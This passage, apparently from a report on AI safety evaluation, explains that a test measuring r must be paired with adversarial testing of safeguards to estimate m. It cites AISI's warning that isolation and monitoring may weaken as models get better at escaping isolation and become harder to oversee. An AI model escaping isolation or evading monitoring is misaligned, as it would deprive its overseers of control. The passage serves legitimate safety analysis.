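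The test measures only r, so m has to come from testing the safeguards against the same kinds of attack, because a filter that stops 99% of common attacks may stop far fewer unusual ones. AISI suggests that isolation and monitoring may also be necessary, but warns that both could become less reliable as models get better at escaping isolation and harder to oversee. A value of m measured for one model may therefore be too low for the next.
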